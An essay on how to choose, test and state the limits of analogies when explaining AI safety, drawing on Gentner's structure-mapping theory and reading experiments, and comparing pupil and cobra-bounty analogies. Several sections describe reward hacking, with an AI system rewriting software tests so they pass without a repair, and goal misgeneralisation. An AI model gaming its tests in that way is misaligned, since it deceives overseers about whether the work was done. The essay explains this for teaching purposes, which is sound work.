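# Analogies in explaining AI safety: how to choose them, test them and state their limits

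## How an analogy explains something

An explanatory analogy helps someone understand an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with a familiar one. A physics teacher who compares electric current with water in a pipe wants pupils to use what they know about plumbing to work out what a circuit will do. Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, often use analogies too. For example, they compare an instruction to an AI system with a king's careless wish, or the position of its developers with that of a child who has inherited a company. Most of the research on how such comparisons work comes from the psychology of learning and from science education. It deals with circuits, atoms and cells, and very little of it deals with AI.

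The *source* of an analogy is what the reader is supposed to know already, in this case the plumbing (psychologists often call it the "base"). The *target* is what the writer wants to explain, here the circuit. The *mapping* lists which part of the source corresponds to which part of the target: pipe to wire, pump to battery, rate of flow to current.

A reader who has the mapping can draw conclusions about the target that nobody has told her, and some of them will be wrong. Because water pours out of a cut pipe, she may expect electricity to leak from a cut wire, when in fact the current stops. Her expectation is a *false inference*, a conclusion that the reader carries over from the source, where it is true, to the target, where it is false. A false inference comes from a *limit* of the analogy, a point at which source and target differ in a way that matters for what the writer is explaining.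 Here, the limit is that water can leave its pipe for the open air, while current needs an unbroken loop. Plenty of other differences are harmless. Pipes are hollow and wires are solid, for example, but that misleads hardly anyone about current. Instead of using an analogy, a writer can give a *literal explanation*, an account of the target in its own terms, which for a circuit means charge, voltage and resistance.

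### Structure-mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that the strength of an analogy depends on the kind of similarity between two things, not on the number of features they share. In her example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both may also happen to be cylindrical, but whether their shapes match doesn't affect how good the analogy is.

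Gentner's theory depends on a distinction between attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object, as in "the sun is yellow." A relation holds between two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." Someone who hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. They keep the relations and drop the attributes, so they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. In Gentner's notation, if the mapping pairs source objects *b₁* and *b₂* with target objects *t₁* and *t₂*, then a relation *R*(*b₁*, *b₂*) becomes *R*(*t₁*, *t₂*), while an attribute *A*(*b₁*) is not carried over.

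The reader first has to think of the source, and people are surprisingly bad at doing that unprompted. Gray and Holyoak, in a review of research on teaching by analogy, describe the classic demonstration from 1980. College students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any single ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students found it unaided. Reading beforehand about a general who split his army into small groups and sent them down separate roads to a fortress added roughly 30 percentage points, and a hint that the story might help added about 30 more. A writer who says outright that one thing is like another has already given the hint, but the reader still needs to know about the source.

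With the source in mind, the reader lines up the relations it shares with the target. If the source has a further relation that is connected to the shared ones but missing from her picture of the target, she infers that it may also hold there. This step, called projection, is how an analogy adds to what she knows. Finally, she checks the inference, because nothing guarantees that it is correct, as Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy*. She can ask whether the parts correspond consistently, whether the inference contradicts anything she knows about the target, and sometimes whether it serves her purpose. Newcomers are poorly placed to check for contradictions because they know so little about the target.

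A theory of analogy must also explain which relations carry over, since any two things stand in many relations. Clement and Gentner (1991) give an example in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*. It rains in both San Francisco and Urbana, and San Francisco has a mime troupe, but the theory should not predict from this that Urbana has one too.

Gentner's answer is the *systematicity principle*. A relation that belongs to a connected system of relations is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, and on paper the two relations look alike. But mass belongs to a system. The gravitational force between the two bodies is

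F = Gmm′/R²

where *m* and *m′* are the two masses, *R* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Change one quantity and others have to change with it. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun would go round the planet. Temperature does none of this work, so people who grasp even vaguely that the comparison is about a central force take "more massive than" over to the atom and leave "hotter than" behind. The links that hold such a system together are relations between relations, which Gentner calls higher-order relations. Cause is the most common one: the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

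Another of her examples compares heat leaving a house in winter to water. A reader may know that a vessel of water can have a lid, and that puncturing the vessel makes the water run out. Either fact could be carried over to the house, but only the second contains a causal chain and explains why a draughty house gets cold.

Clement and Gentner tested the principle in three experiments. They wrote pairs of passages about invented creatures on fictional planets, so that participants could not answer from general knowledge. The same facts appeared either in a causal structure that both passages shared or in one that they did not. In the first experiment, participants chose which of two matching facts belonged in the analogy, and they preferred the fact in the shared structure. In the other two, they made predictions about the target, and they predicted what followed from the shared structure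 rather than something equally plausible that was not connected to it.

Researchers explain the selection in different ways. The psychologist Keith Holyoak has put more weight on the reader's goal, and at one point defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. Clement and Gentner object that this gives no guidance when the reader has no particular goal. The disagreement is less important for someone choosing an analogy, because both camps expect causal relations to matter most. Gray and Holyoak cite evidence that people draw analogical inferences more readily from "A causes B" than from "A occurs before B".

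Gentner's earlier report, *Generative Analogies as Mental Models* (1981), states that a researcher can use an analogy's structure to predict which inferences people will draw, but that these inferences may be right or wrong. For example, when the atom is compared to the solar system, readers carry over "revolves around" because it is closely connected to the other relations in the system, but physicists long ago gave up the idea that electrons travel round the nucleus in planetary orbits.

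### Current as water, current as a crowd

All of this may describe only how people talk, not how they think. People say that current "flows", but they may reason about circuits in some other way and borrow the vocabulary of water afterwards. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out to test whether people actually reason with such analogies. They needed circuit problems in which the vocabulary gave no help, and two familiar sources that would lead people to different answers. They used flowing water and a moving crowd, the comparisons that people most often produced on their own.

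| Electric circuit | Flowing water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|
| wire | pipe | wide corridor |
| battery | pump or reservoir | loudspeaker urging the crowd on |
| resistor | narrow section of pipe | gate in a barrier |
| voltage | water pressure | how hard the crowd pushes |
| current | rate of flow | number passing a point per second |

Both mappings yield Ohm's law, the basic law of simple circuits, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance (*I* = *V*/*R*). In both, flow increases with push and decreases with obstruction. The problems were about how the current in a circuit with one battery and one resistor changes when a second battery or a second resistor is added, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

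It is easy to guess that two batteries in series double the current and two resistors in series halve it. The parallel cases are counterintuitive. Two identical batteries in parallel give the same current as one, and two identical resistors in parallel let through twice as much as one.

Water is a good analogy for batteries, provided the battery is compared to a reservoir. The pressure at a reservoir's outlet depends on the height of the water, not the amount. Stacking one reservoir on top of another doubles the height, which doubles the flow. Placing them side by side changes neither the height nor the flow, though the water lasts longer. The crowd analogy, in which batteries are loudspeakers, doesn't give a similar prediction, because it is far from obvious what two loudspeakers side by side should do.

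With resistors, the advantage switches to the crowd analogy. People tend to see a narrow pipe as an obstacle, and two obstacles seem worse than one however they are arranged. Two narrow pipes side by side actually carry more water than one, so the mistake comes from how people picture the pipes. People think of a gate as a way through as well as a barrier, so they can see that two gates in a row slow a crowd down, while two side by side let twice as many people through. One participant, reasoning with pipes, predicted less current through parallel resistors, but she quickly reached the correct answer when the experimenter suggested a crowd.

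In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics compared each of the four circuits with the simple one, then reported how they had thought about electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed only those who had used one picture throughout: seven who thought of a fluid, all of whom had answered questions about reservoirs correctly, and eight who thought of moving objects. (The 1981 report gives nine and seven.) As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report this interaction as significant at the 5% level, with F(1,13) = 4.53, but the standard threshold is 4.67, so the result is better described as borderline.

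These students had chosen their own analogies, and perhaps the two groups differed in other ways. A difference in general ability would not easily produce opposite strengths, but the second experiment was a cleaner test because it taught students the analogy. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics read a one-page explanation that compared circuits to a reservoir, a pump or a crowd of mice running through gates. The crowd analogy did help with parallel resistors. In the mice group, 93% of answers put the current as greater than or equal to that with a single resistor, against 63% in the two water groups together. On voltage, which stays the same, the mice group was right 86% of the time, the pump group 42% and the reservoir group 50%. In a second task, students marked values on scales, and the difference in current was in the same direction but too small to be significant.

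The prediction that the reservoir group would excel at parallel batteries failed. Only 40% of its answers on voltage were correct, compared with 64% for the mice group and 33% for the pump group, and the differences were not significant. On the scales, the mice group did best, with 86% correct.

Gentner and Gentner then looked at what the students knew about the sources. The reservoir group got 35% right when asked how fast water would flow from combined reservoirs. They had never grasped the difference between stacked and side-by-side reservoirs, so they could hardly apply it to electricity. Later interviews showed that many people imagine water leaving its source strongly and weakening as it travels round the pipes, and that they hold the matching wrong belief about electricity. The science educator Keith Taber, in *Current only slows down at the resistor*, similarly describes a pupil,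 Amy, whose mistaken picture of water circuits gave her a mistaken idea of electric ones. This failure differs from a false inference as defined above, because the belief was already false of the source.

The experiments are small, and half of the second one did not come out as planned, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the opposite strengths in the first experiment and the success of the mice analogy on parallel resistors are hard to explain by vocabulary alone. People at least sometimes reason with the source they have in mind, and its gaps carry over into their reasoning.

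### What AI safety writers have to explain

Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from *training*. Engineers start with a network of adjustable values, often billions of them. The network produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the values slightly in the direction that should raise the score. The computer repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but nobody writes the finished behaviour line by line. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which is difficult partly because the score is only a proxy for that intention. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the task the measure stands for. Suppose engineers want a system to repair faulty software and score it by how many automatic tests the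 repaired program passes. The system could get a perfect score by rewriting the tests so that they all pass, without repairing the software.

Writers on AI safety have good reason to use analogies. Gray and Holyoak, writing about science teaching, consider analogy especially useful when learners cannot perceive the target directly because it is too small, too large or too abstract. They cite a review of college biochemistry textbooks in which about 90% of the analogies used something concrete to explain something abstract. Training an AI model is abstract in this way, because there is nothing to look at except numbers, and no single number means much to a reader. Some claims about AI safety also concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the writer cannot point to an example.

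The technical vocabulary itself contains comparisons. A "reward" in training is a number that steers the adjustments to the system, and the word comes from the treats people give animals and children. We can ask whether a newcomer who meets the word goes on to reason about treats and imagine a system that craves them, just as Gentner and Gentner asked about "flowing" electricity.

### Explaining, arguing and setting a mood

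King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, gets his wish, and finds that he cannot eat. A writer might use this story in an article on reward hacking for three quite different purposes.

One use of an analogy is to explain a claim. A story in which a wish is granted to the letter but defeats its purpose can help a reader understand how an AI system could score well without doing what its designers intended. She may still think this will never happen, but the explanation has worked if she understands the claim she is rejecting.

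Another use is to argue that the claim is true, reasoning that because the king's wish went wrong, instructions to powerful AI systems will go wrong too. The comparison then has to meet a much higher standard, because there must be some reason to think that whatever ruined the king is also present in the AI system. How much an analogy can contribute to such an argument is disputed. Gentner's 2025 overview lists instruction and persuasion as separate uses of analogy, though the same mental process may serve both.

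A writer may also use the king to create a mood of greed and doom. Such comparisons are common in literature. Gentner observes that when Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope, not that she is yellow, hot or gaseous. Gentner and Clement compare scientific analogies, such as the one between electricity and flowing water, with expressive ones, such as "the moon, the massy pearl of night". The comparison to a pearl is not meant to teach astronomy, and readers learn none from it.

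A single sentence about the king can explain a claim, but it may also convince or alarm the reader when the writer only meant to explain. To avoid this, the writer can say that the story illustrates what the claim means, and then give the evidence for the claim separately.

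## What makes an explanatory analogy good

An analogy takes up space and attention that could go to a literal explanation, so it is worth using only if readers understand more than they would have without it. Psychologists and science educators have compared analogies with literal explanations many times. The results are mixed, and seem to depend largely on what the researchers asked readers afterwards and on how good the analogies were. None of the studies in this section is about explaining AI.

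### When analogies beat literal explanations

*Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (Donnelly and McDaniel, 1993) reports four experiments in which people learned scientific concepts either from a literal explanation or through an analogy, then took a multiple-choice test. Some questions asked for basic details. Others were *inference questions*, whose answers had to be worked out from the text because it didn't state them. Literal explanations consistently led to better answers on the details, and analogies to better answers on the inference questions. This pattern was strong among people who knew little science, which is encouraging for anyone writing for newcomers.

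Writers can avoid the loss of detail. McDaniel and Donnelly (1996), in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, found that highlighting key words in a text that contained an analogy brought factual learning back to about the level of literal text. Adding schematic pictures made no difference. They also tested elaborative interrogation, which prompts readers to explain why a stated fact is true. It improved both factual learning and inference, with or without an analogy, so a writer with room for only one aid might do better to ask readers such a question.

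Analogies may not help readers who already know the subject. In *Analogy with knowledgeable learners*, Donnelly and McDaniel (2000) used concepts that were familiar to their college students. An analogy helped when the presentation discouraged students from drawing on what they knew, but lowered their scores when the presentation encouraged them to. One plausible explanation is that people who can reason about the subject directly gain nothing from an analogy. A software engineer who understands how training works may be better off without the analogies of the king or the child heir.

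Other researchers found that analogies gave readers no advantage in drawing inferences. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology*, an article in the *Philippine Journal of Psychology*, cites a 1987 study by Halpern in which readers of analogical and literal texts did equally well on inference questions. It also cites a 1988 report by Vosniadou and Schommer that analogies did not necessarily lead to more inferences, though they did not lead to more wrong ones either.

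The most favourable conclusion about analogies comes from science education. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science*, gave schoolchildren and college students texts about day and night or the seasons, with or without analogies. Few participants in either group learned the correct explanation, but those who read the analogies improved more on their earlier explanations, remembered more, and made fewer invalid inferences when they recalled the text. Vosniadou and Skopeliti conclude that teachers can use analogies "without reservation".

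That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The main measure credited any step towards the scientific explanation, which is a sensible way to detect partial learning, but a reader who has taken a step may still be wrong. Adding an analogy to a text that already explains the subject also makes the comparison unfair, because those readers get two explanations while the comparison group gets one. Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer (2026), in *Like a coin spinning in the air*, raise this objection to several earlier studies and designed their own experiment to avoid it.

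Meinsma and colleagues gave 1,167 Dutch adults a short news article about a new quantum computer. One group read only the article. The others also read a paragraph explaining one of two quantum phenomena, either literally or with a metaphor (a term the researchers use to include analogies). The metaphor was a spinning coin for superposition, in which a particle is in two states at once until someone measures it, and a pair of dice for entanglement, in which measuring one particle affects another. Readers then described the phenomenon in their own words and earned up to four points for the elements they mentioned. They averaged 0.19 points with no explanation, 0.62 with the literal one and 0.49 with the metaphor. Both explanations helped, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Readers rated their own understanding of the article slightly lower with either explanation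 than with none.

This is the largest study here and the closest to what a journalist does, so it should lower expectations. But it doesn't contradict Donnelly and McDaniel, because readers earned points by reproducing parts of the explanation, which is closer to answering a question about details than an inference question. The metaphors were also weak, as Meinsma and colleagues admit. A real coin is never heads and tails at once, and one die doesn't determine what another shows, so both metaphors require the reader to imagine that the familiar object has the property the writer wants to explain. When 22 people who worked with quantum physics rated the metaphors beforehand, the coin scored 4.13 out of 7, the highest of the five metaphors for superposition.

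The quality of analogies also varied in an experiment reported in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 44 Chinese high-school students answered questions about unfamiliar science. Half received textbook explanations, and the other half received the same explanations preceded by analogies from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The analogies improved accuracy in biology but not in physics, and raised students' confidence in both. The researchers had judged both biology analogies correct and satisfying. They had deliberately included one physics analogy that was wrong, and the other asked students to imagine something that doesn't exist. The difference may therefore be due more to bad analogies than to the subject, though the students also said that the physics explanations were short and clear enough without help.

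### Six criteria

The criteria below draw on these studies and on the advice in Gray and Holyoak's *Teaching by Analogy* (2021). Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and some items have much better support than others.

1. Readers know how the source works.
2. The relation that matters in the target is present in the source.
3. The writer spells out the correspondences.
4. The source suggests few tempting false inferences.
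5. The analogy serves one stated point.
6. The source does not bring in emotion that does the persuading.

**Readers know how the source works.** Readers can carry over only what they know about the source, so recognising it is not enough, as Gentner and Gentner's reservoir group showed. Gray and Holyoak cite several studies in which people with more prior knowledge gained more from analogies, although the minimum they need may be fairly low. They advise teachers to explain the source in full before turning to the target, because people map more accurately from what they understand to what they don't than the other way round. The writer should also supply the source. Donnelly (1990), in *Does analogy enhance comprehension of scientific concepts?*, found that people did worse when they had to come up with one themselves.

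**The source contains the relation that matters.** This follows from structure-mapping, since an analogy carries over relations. For example, amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, lose a molecule of water at each point where they join. GPT-4o compared this to combining materials to construct a building. A biology teacher who worked with Shao and colleagues said that this comparison missed the essence of the reaction, and instead told her class that connecting three classrooms means knocking through two walls. In her version, as in the reaction, joining two things requires removing something.

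Comparisons that state only a shared property fail this criterion. For example, "AI, like cigarettes, could do more harm than good" doesn't explain *how* AI could do harm, and the reader may start thinking about whether the claim is true of cigarettes. If a sentence is just as informative without its comparison, the writer should cut the comparison.

**The writer spells out the correspondences.** Newcomers often can't tell which parts of a source are meant to correspond to the target. Gray and Holyoak describe a 1990 study by Bean and colleagues that compared a cell to a factory for high-school students. One group got a picture, a study guide and explicit instruction in the mapping, such as that mitochondria correspond to the power plant because both supply energy. This group outperformed those that had only the study guide or an ordinary textbook chapter. May (2001), a dissertation on science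 texts, likewise found that elaborate analogies, with pictures and explicit similarities, improved students' explanations and drawings. Both studies combined pictures with explicit mappings, so it is hard to say how much each of these features contributed.

A museum experiment with 110 children aged six to eight shows why the mapping may need so much help. In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) had some of the children compare two model buildings, one steadied by a diagonal brace and one that wobbled because its extra beam was horizontal. The buildings were otherwise nearly identical for some of these children and differed in several ways for others. Later, each child had to steady a wobbly frame with one beam. Those who had compared nearly identical buildings were more likely to place it diagonally than those who had compared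 dissimilar ones, who did no better than children who had made no comparison. However, both kinds of comparison had helped on an earlier building task that the children did with their families. Even the dissimilar buildings looked more alike than a pupil and a network of adjustable numbers do, so a reader is unlikely to match the parts of a pupil and a network unaided.

Having readers do some of the mapping themselves may also help. In one of Donnelly's experiments, people who had to map the familiar side of an analogy onto the unfamiliar side did as well on inference questions as on basic details. But Gray and Holyoak warn that this is probably too demanding for people who are new to a concept. A writer could give the main correspondences first and then ask the reader to work out one more.

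**The source leads readers to few false inferences.** Almost every analogy has limits, so it helps to predict which false inferences readers are likely to draw. The systematicity principle suggests that a writer can do this by listing what causes what in the source and checking whether each relation holds in the target. Gray and Holyoak also suggest adjusting the description of the source to fit the target better and telling students which parts don't carry over.

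The biology teacher in Shao and colleagues' study rejected a high-speed lift as an analogy for how proteins speed up reactions, because lifts carry things and she was already using a conveyor belt to explain how other proteins transport molecules. An analogy can also mislead by leaving something out. The immune system analogy mentioned only the cells that release antibodies, not those that recognise an invader. Students who had read it were 27 percentage points less accurate on one question, and some of them seemed to think the antibody-releasing cells did the recognising. Two of the students interviewed said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

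**The analogy serves one stated point.** Each extra correspondence adds something to remember and another chance of error. Both teachers in Shao and colleagues' study advised using an analogy for only part of a concept. The physics teacher said that falling dominoes work well for the chain reaction in nuclear fission, but that nothing familiar corresponds to the conversion of mass into energy, and that an analogy that tries to cover both will go wrong. This is the opinion of two teachers, but it fits what psychologists know about mental effort. According to Gray and Holyoak, comparing two things uses the same limited resources that a learner needs for the new material, and some research suggests that analogies can even harm less able students. Readers also know which other parallels to ignore if the writer states the point, for example by writing "This comparison is about how a score can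 rise while the work stays undone."

**The source does not persuade by stirring emotion.** Someone who compares AI research to breeding a plague may frighten readers without explaining anything. There is less evidence for this criterion than for the others. Meinsma and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that found metaphors slightly more persuasive than literal messages, though one estimated that the effect in the next study could go in either direction. Their own metaphors had no effect on attitudes to quantum technology, but these used coins and dice, which stir little emotion, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a plague metaphor. The main reason for the criterion is fairness, since a reader should be able to understand a claim and still reject it. One way to check is to replace the source with a duller one that has the same relation.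 If the claim then feels much weaker, the emotion was probably part of what made it persuasive.

A writer can repair some of these faults by adding missing correspondences or narrowing the analogy to one point. But if the source lacks the relation that matters, the writer needs another source.

A language model asked to follow such criteria can still produce a flawed analogy. Shao and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose familiar objects that were unlike the target but had very similar relations. Only 16 of its 30 analogies were free of errors, and adding more rules to the instructions did not change that share. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to check the mapping.

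### Two ways to explain reward hacking

Suppose a writer wants to explain reward hacking to someone who has never heard of it, with the example of an AI system that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the software.

One possible source is a pupil who learns the marking scheme instead of the subject. Another is a popular story, usually set in Delhi under British rule, in which the government pays a bounty for dead cobras and people breed cobras to collect it. It is doubtful that this happened, so a writer who uses it should call it a story.

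| Reward hacking | Pupil | Cobra bounty |
|---|---|---|
| engineers | teacher | government |
| AI system | pupil | people who breed cobras |
| task: repair the software | learn the subject | reduce the number of cobras |
| measure: tests passed | marks | dead cobras handed in |
| training favours whatever scores well | the pupil favours whatever earns marks | people do whatever earns the bounty |
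| shortcut: rewrite the tests | memorise the phrases that earn marks | breed cobras and kill them |
| result: full score, faulty software | high marks, little understanding | bounties paid, as many wild cobras as before |

The pupil analogy invites at least three false inferences. The pupil knows what her teacher wants and chooses to do something else, so readers may think that a system must understand its task and decide to cheat. But training can produce reward hacking without any such decision, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. The pupil has also read the marking scheme, so readers may think that engineers could solve the problem by hiding the scoring rule, but a system can find a high-scoring shortcut by trial and error. Finally, a pupil who memorises the right phrases probably learns some of the subject, so readers may assume that a system that games its score has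 done part of its task, even though a system that rewrites the tests may have repaired nothing.

The cobra story also suggests deliberate cheating, and because the breeders want money, it can strengthen the false idea that a system craves its reward. In the usual ending, the government cancels the bounty, the breeders release their worthless snakes, and the city ends up with more cobras than it started with. Readers may wrongly conclude that reward hacking always leaves things worse than they were before, or that removing the reward causes the damage. Even careful people can miss loopholes in a score, but the story makes the officials look foolish, which suggests that a careful engineer would have nothing to worry about.

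The verdicts below are judgements, not the results of a test on readers.

| Criterion | Pupil | Cobra bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Readers know how the source works | Yes. Almost everyone has taken exams. | Partly. People understand bounties, but many will need to hear the story. |
| The relation that matters is present | Yes. Marks can rise without learning. | Yes. Payments can rise without any fall in the number of cobras. |
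| The correspondences are easy to spell out | Yes. | Less so. Live cobras are the problem and dead ones are the measure. |
| Few tempting false inferences | Some, mostly about intention. | More, including greed, a backlash and foolish officials. |
| Serves one stated point | Yes. | Only if the writer leaves out the release of the snakes. |
| Emotion does not do the persuading | Mild disapproval of cheating. | Fear of snakes and scorn for the officials. |

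The pupil is the better choice for a newcomer, and the writer can improve the analogy by following Gray and Holyoak's advice to adjust the source. In the adjusted version, nobody shows the pupil the marking scheme. She does hundreds of practice papers, sees only her marks, and gradually repeats whatever has earned marks before. She ends up writing phrases that examiners reward but that she can't explain. Because she doesn't set out to cheat and has never seen the scheme, readers are much less likely to draw two of the false inferences. She is also closer to a system in training, because repeated scoring has shaped what she does. The writer still has to say that a system may score highly without doing any useful work.

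The cobra story would suit a case in which a government rewards companies for the number of safety problems they report in their own AI products, and a company leaves easy faults in place to report later. Like the breeders, the company understands the rule and wants the money. The inferences about greed and deliberate cheating, which were false of the system in training, would be true of the company.

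## Why an unfamiliar analogy makes a topic harder

A biology teacher might compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Ribosomes, the tiny structures that make proteins, correspond to the cooks, and the proteins to the dishes. Gray and Holyoak use this example to explain that a learner has to understand why the source behaves as it does before she can transfer that knowledge to the target. Pupils already understand the kitchen because they know what cooks do. If the teacher compared the cell to an oil refinery instead, many of them would have to learn about refineries before the analogy could help them understand cells.

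### How an error spreads

Suppose a writer who likes cricket wants to explain that a human reviewer checks only the decisions an AI system passes to her. He compares her to the third umpire, an official who sits away from the field and studies video replays when the players or the other umpires ask for a ruling. A reader who doesn't follow cricket has to learn what a third umpire does, remember it while reading about the AI system, and match the reviewer to the third umpire and the system to the umpires on the field before drawing a conclusion about the reviewer.

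A mistake at any of these steps affects the ones after it. If the reader thinks that the third umpire watches every ball and overrules every bad decision, she can match the parts perfectly and still conclude that the reviewer will catch all of the system's mistakes, when the reviewer sees only the ones the system passes on. Her error comes from a wrong belief about cricket, and she is unlikely to notice it because she knows even less about checking AI systems.

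Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gets each of the four steps right nine times out of ten, and that the steps are independent. She then reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If she already knows the source well, the first two steps take almost no effort, and her chance rises to about 0.9² = 0.81. This calculation ignores that real readers reread and may go back to the source when a conclusion seems odd, though a newcomer often can't tell that a conclusion is odd.

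### Unknown, half-known and invented sources

Sometimes the reader has never heard of the thing a topic is compared to. Dahlgren's *AI safety lingo* uses analogies to explain technical terms, including embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they are reasoning about. Dahlgren contrasts this with playing The Sims, a computer game in which the player directs simulated people from outside their world. The name means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the game, but at least she knows she is missing something. Dahlgren also helps her by then discussing video games in general.

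The problem is harder to notice when the reader knows the source by name but not the part the analogy relies on. The philosopher Pruss (2015), in *education about sports*, observes that many worthwhile texts use comparisons with sports that readers were never properly taught, and he admits that he doesn't understand most of these sports. Nearly everyone has heard of golf and baseball, so the writer and the reader may both fail to realise that the comparison hasn't worked.

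The same thing can happen in teaching. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology* describes students learning about Freud's three parts of the mind, the id, the ego and the superego, through a comparison with hydraulic pressure. Most students have heard of hydraulic brakes, but a student who doesn't know that pressure on a trapped liquid spreads through all of it can't use that fact to understand how a suppressed urge might come out somewhere else. Gentner and Gentner's reservoir group had a similar problem with combined reservoirs.

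Whether a source is familiar depends on the reader. Hayes and Tierney (1980), in *Increasing background knowledge through analogy*, treated analogy as a way of giving readers the background knowledge they need for a new subject. An American newspaper could use baseball to explain cricket, since the bowler does roughly what a pitcher does and both games have runs and outs. Explaining baseball through cricket would be more useful to a reader in India, and someone who knows neither game would have two sets of rules to learn.

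Finally, the writer may have invented the source. Take this parable, made up for the purpose:

> A king's keepers breed birds to guide travellers through the mountains. They raise the birds in a valley where blue lamps mark every safe path, and breed only from those whose travellers arrive. The birds then go to work in the high passes, where blue lamps mark the cliffs, and they fly to the lamps.

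Suppose a writer invents a story about lamp keepers to explain *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI system learns to pursue something that happened to go along with success in training, and keeps pursuing it when the two no longer go together. Because the writer knows that no reader has heard the story before, she is more likely to explain it properly. But readers can't tell at first which details matter to the analogy. They may wonder whether it is important that the lamps are blue or that the keepers work for a king.

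Readers can work out what carries over from an unfamiliar analogy if the text makes the causes clear, as Clement and Gentner's participants did with invented creatures. In the parable, the reader therefore needs to see that the birds follow lamps *because* of how the keepers chose them. If the writer leaves that out to make the story more elegant, the reader has little to carry over.

### Evidence from reading experiments

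Researchers, including Vosniadou and Skopeliti, often explain the mixed results on analogies partly by what readers already know, usually about the target. Two experiments with college students looked at knowledge of the source instead. In the first, students understood little about weather systems but differed in how much they knew about an everyday situation that works in a similar way. They read a text about weather either with or without the analogy to that situation. The four groups were small, with 24 to 30 students each. The researchers presented two phases of the experiment as unrelated studies, run by different people in different places, so students had little reason to connect them.

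Students who knew more about the everyday situation did better afterwards at judging sentences about weather, and their essays contained more weather concepts. On its own, this is weak evidence about analogies, because the researchers couldn't assign that knowledge at random. Students who know more about one subject often know more about others, or are better readers.

More tellingly, the analogy's effect depended on how well students knew the everyday situation it drew on. Among students who knew that situation well, those who read the analogy had fewer misconceptions about weather than those who read the text without it. This interaction appeared on only one of the measures, and it isn't evidence that the analogy harmed students who didn't know the situation.

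In the second experiment, students said what they were thinking as they read. The analogy narrowed the prior knowledge they drew on and affected how they processed the information about weather. That is useful when the reader knows the source of the analogy well. If her knowledge of it is patchy, the analogy may lead her to rely on that patchy knowledge instead of other things she knows that would have helped.

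A writer might hope to solve the problem by teaching the source thoroughly first. Caplan and Schooler (1999), in *On the use of analogy in text-based memory and comprehension*, tested something close to this. Participants read one or two passages about source topics, then one about an analogous target. Some processed the source passages in a more complex way than others. Caplan and Schooler also varied what they told participants about the analogy: nothing, a title stating that the topics were analogous, or that title plus a description of the topics' shared structure.

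Complex processing of the source improved memory of the target only when participants saw the title without the description, and improved inferences about the target only when they had read two source passages. Caplan and Schooler suggest that the benefit depends on whether readers work from an abstract structure or recall a particular example. Neither result shows an analogy doing harm. But most writers give only one source, once, and in that situation complex processing didn't improve inferences. A second source might help, though the reader would then have three topics to learn.

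Analogies also make a text longer, even when the source is familiar. In *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), analogies added an average of 188 words to science texts of about 550 words. The analogies included comparisons of vision to a camera, blood circulation to a city's plumbing, and lightning to feet rubbing on a carpet. In the first experiment, with 83 students, those who read the analogies scored no better overall on comprehension tests than those who didn't.

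For the second experiment, Wiley and colleagues dropped the comparison of the atom with the solar system, the only analogy that, judging by the scores, had not helped. They also moved the other analogies from the beginning of the texts into the discussion of the target. The revised analogies did improve comprehension. One likely reason is that students no longer had to remember the whole source until the target appeared. But the researchers had also added new topics and a practice test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new position alone.

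### The orangutan and the chimpanzee

One argument about AI risk is that humans have power over other apes because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI could have similar power over humans. In their short summary of this argument, Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe an orangutan that uses a stick to control juice, while humans control the orangutan. They then ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

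Another writer on AI risk found this baffling and rewrote it. In the new version, the writer points out that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but people are more powerful because they are more intelligent. People can destroy chimpanzees' habitats or put them in zoos. The writer ends by asking whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

| Original | Rewrite | What the reader no longer has to do | What is lost |
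|---|---|---|---|
| orangutan | chimpanzee | picture a less familiar animal | nothing the argument needs |
| a stick that controls juice | strength compared with intelligence | work out why the stick matters | an ape using its own intelligence to control something |
| humans "control" the orangutan | humans destroy habitats and run zoos | interpret an unusual use of the word | a single word for what both apes and humans do |
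| orangutans invent humans | a more intelligent species exists | imagine something that never happened | the correspondence with people who build AI |

Changing the animal probably makes the least difference, since most people know orangutans well enough. The stick and the juice are a bigger obstacle, because the reader has to learn a new fact about the source that she hardly needs. The rewrite replaces that detail with the causal relation she needs to carry over, that people are more powerful *because* they are more intelligent.

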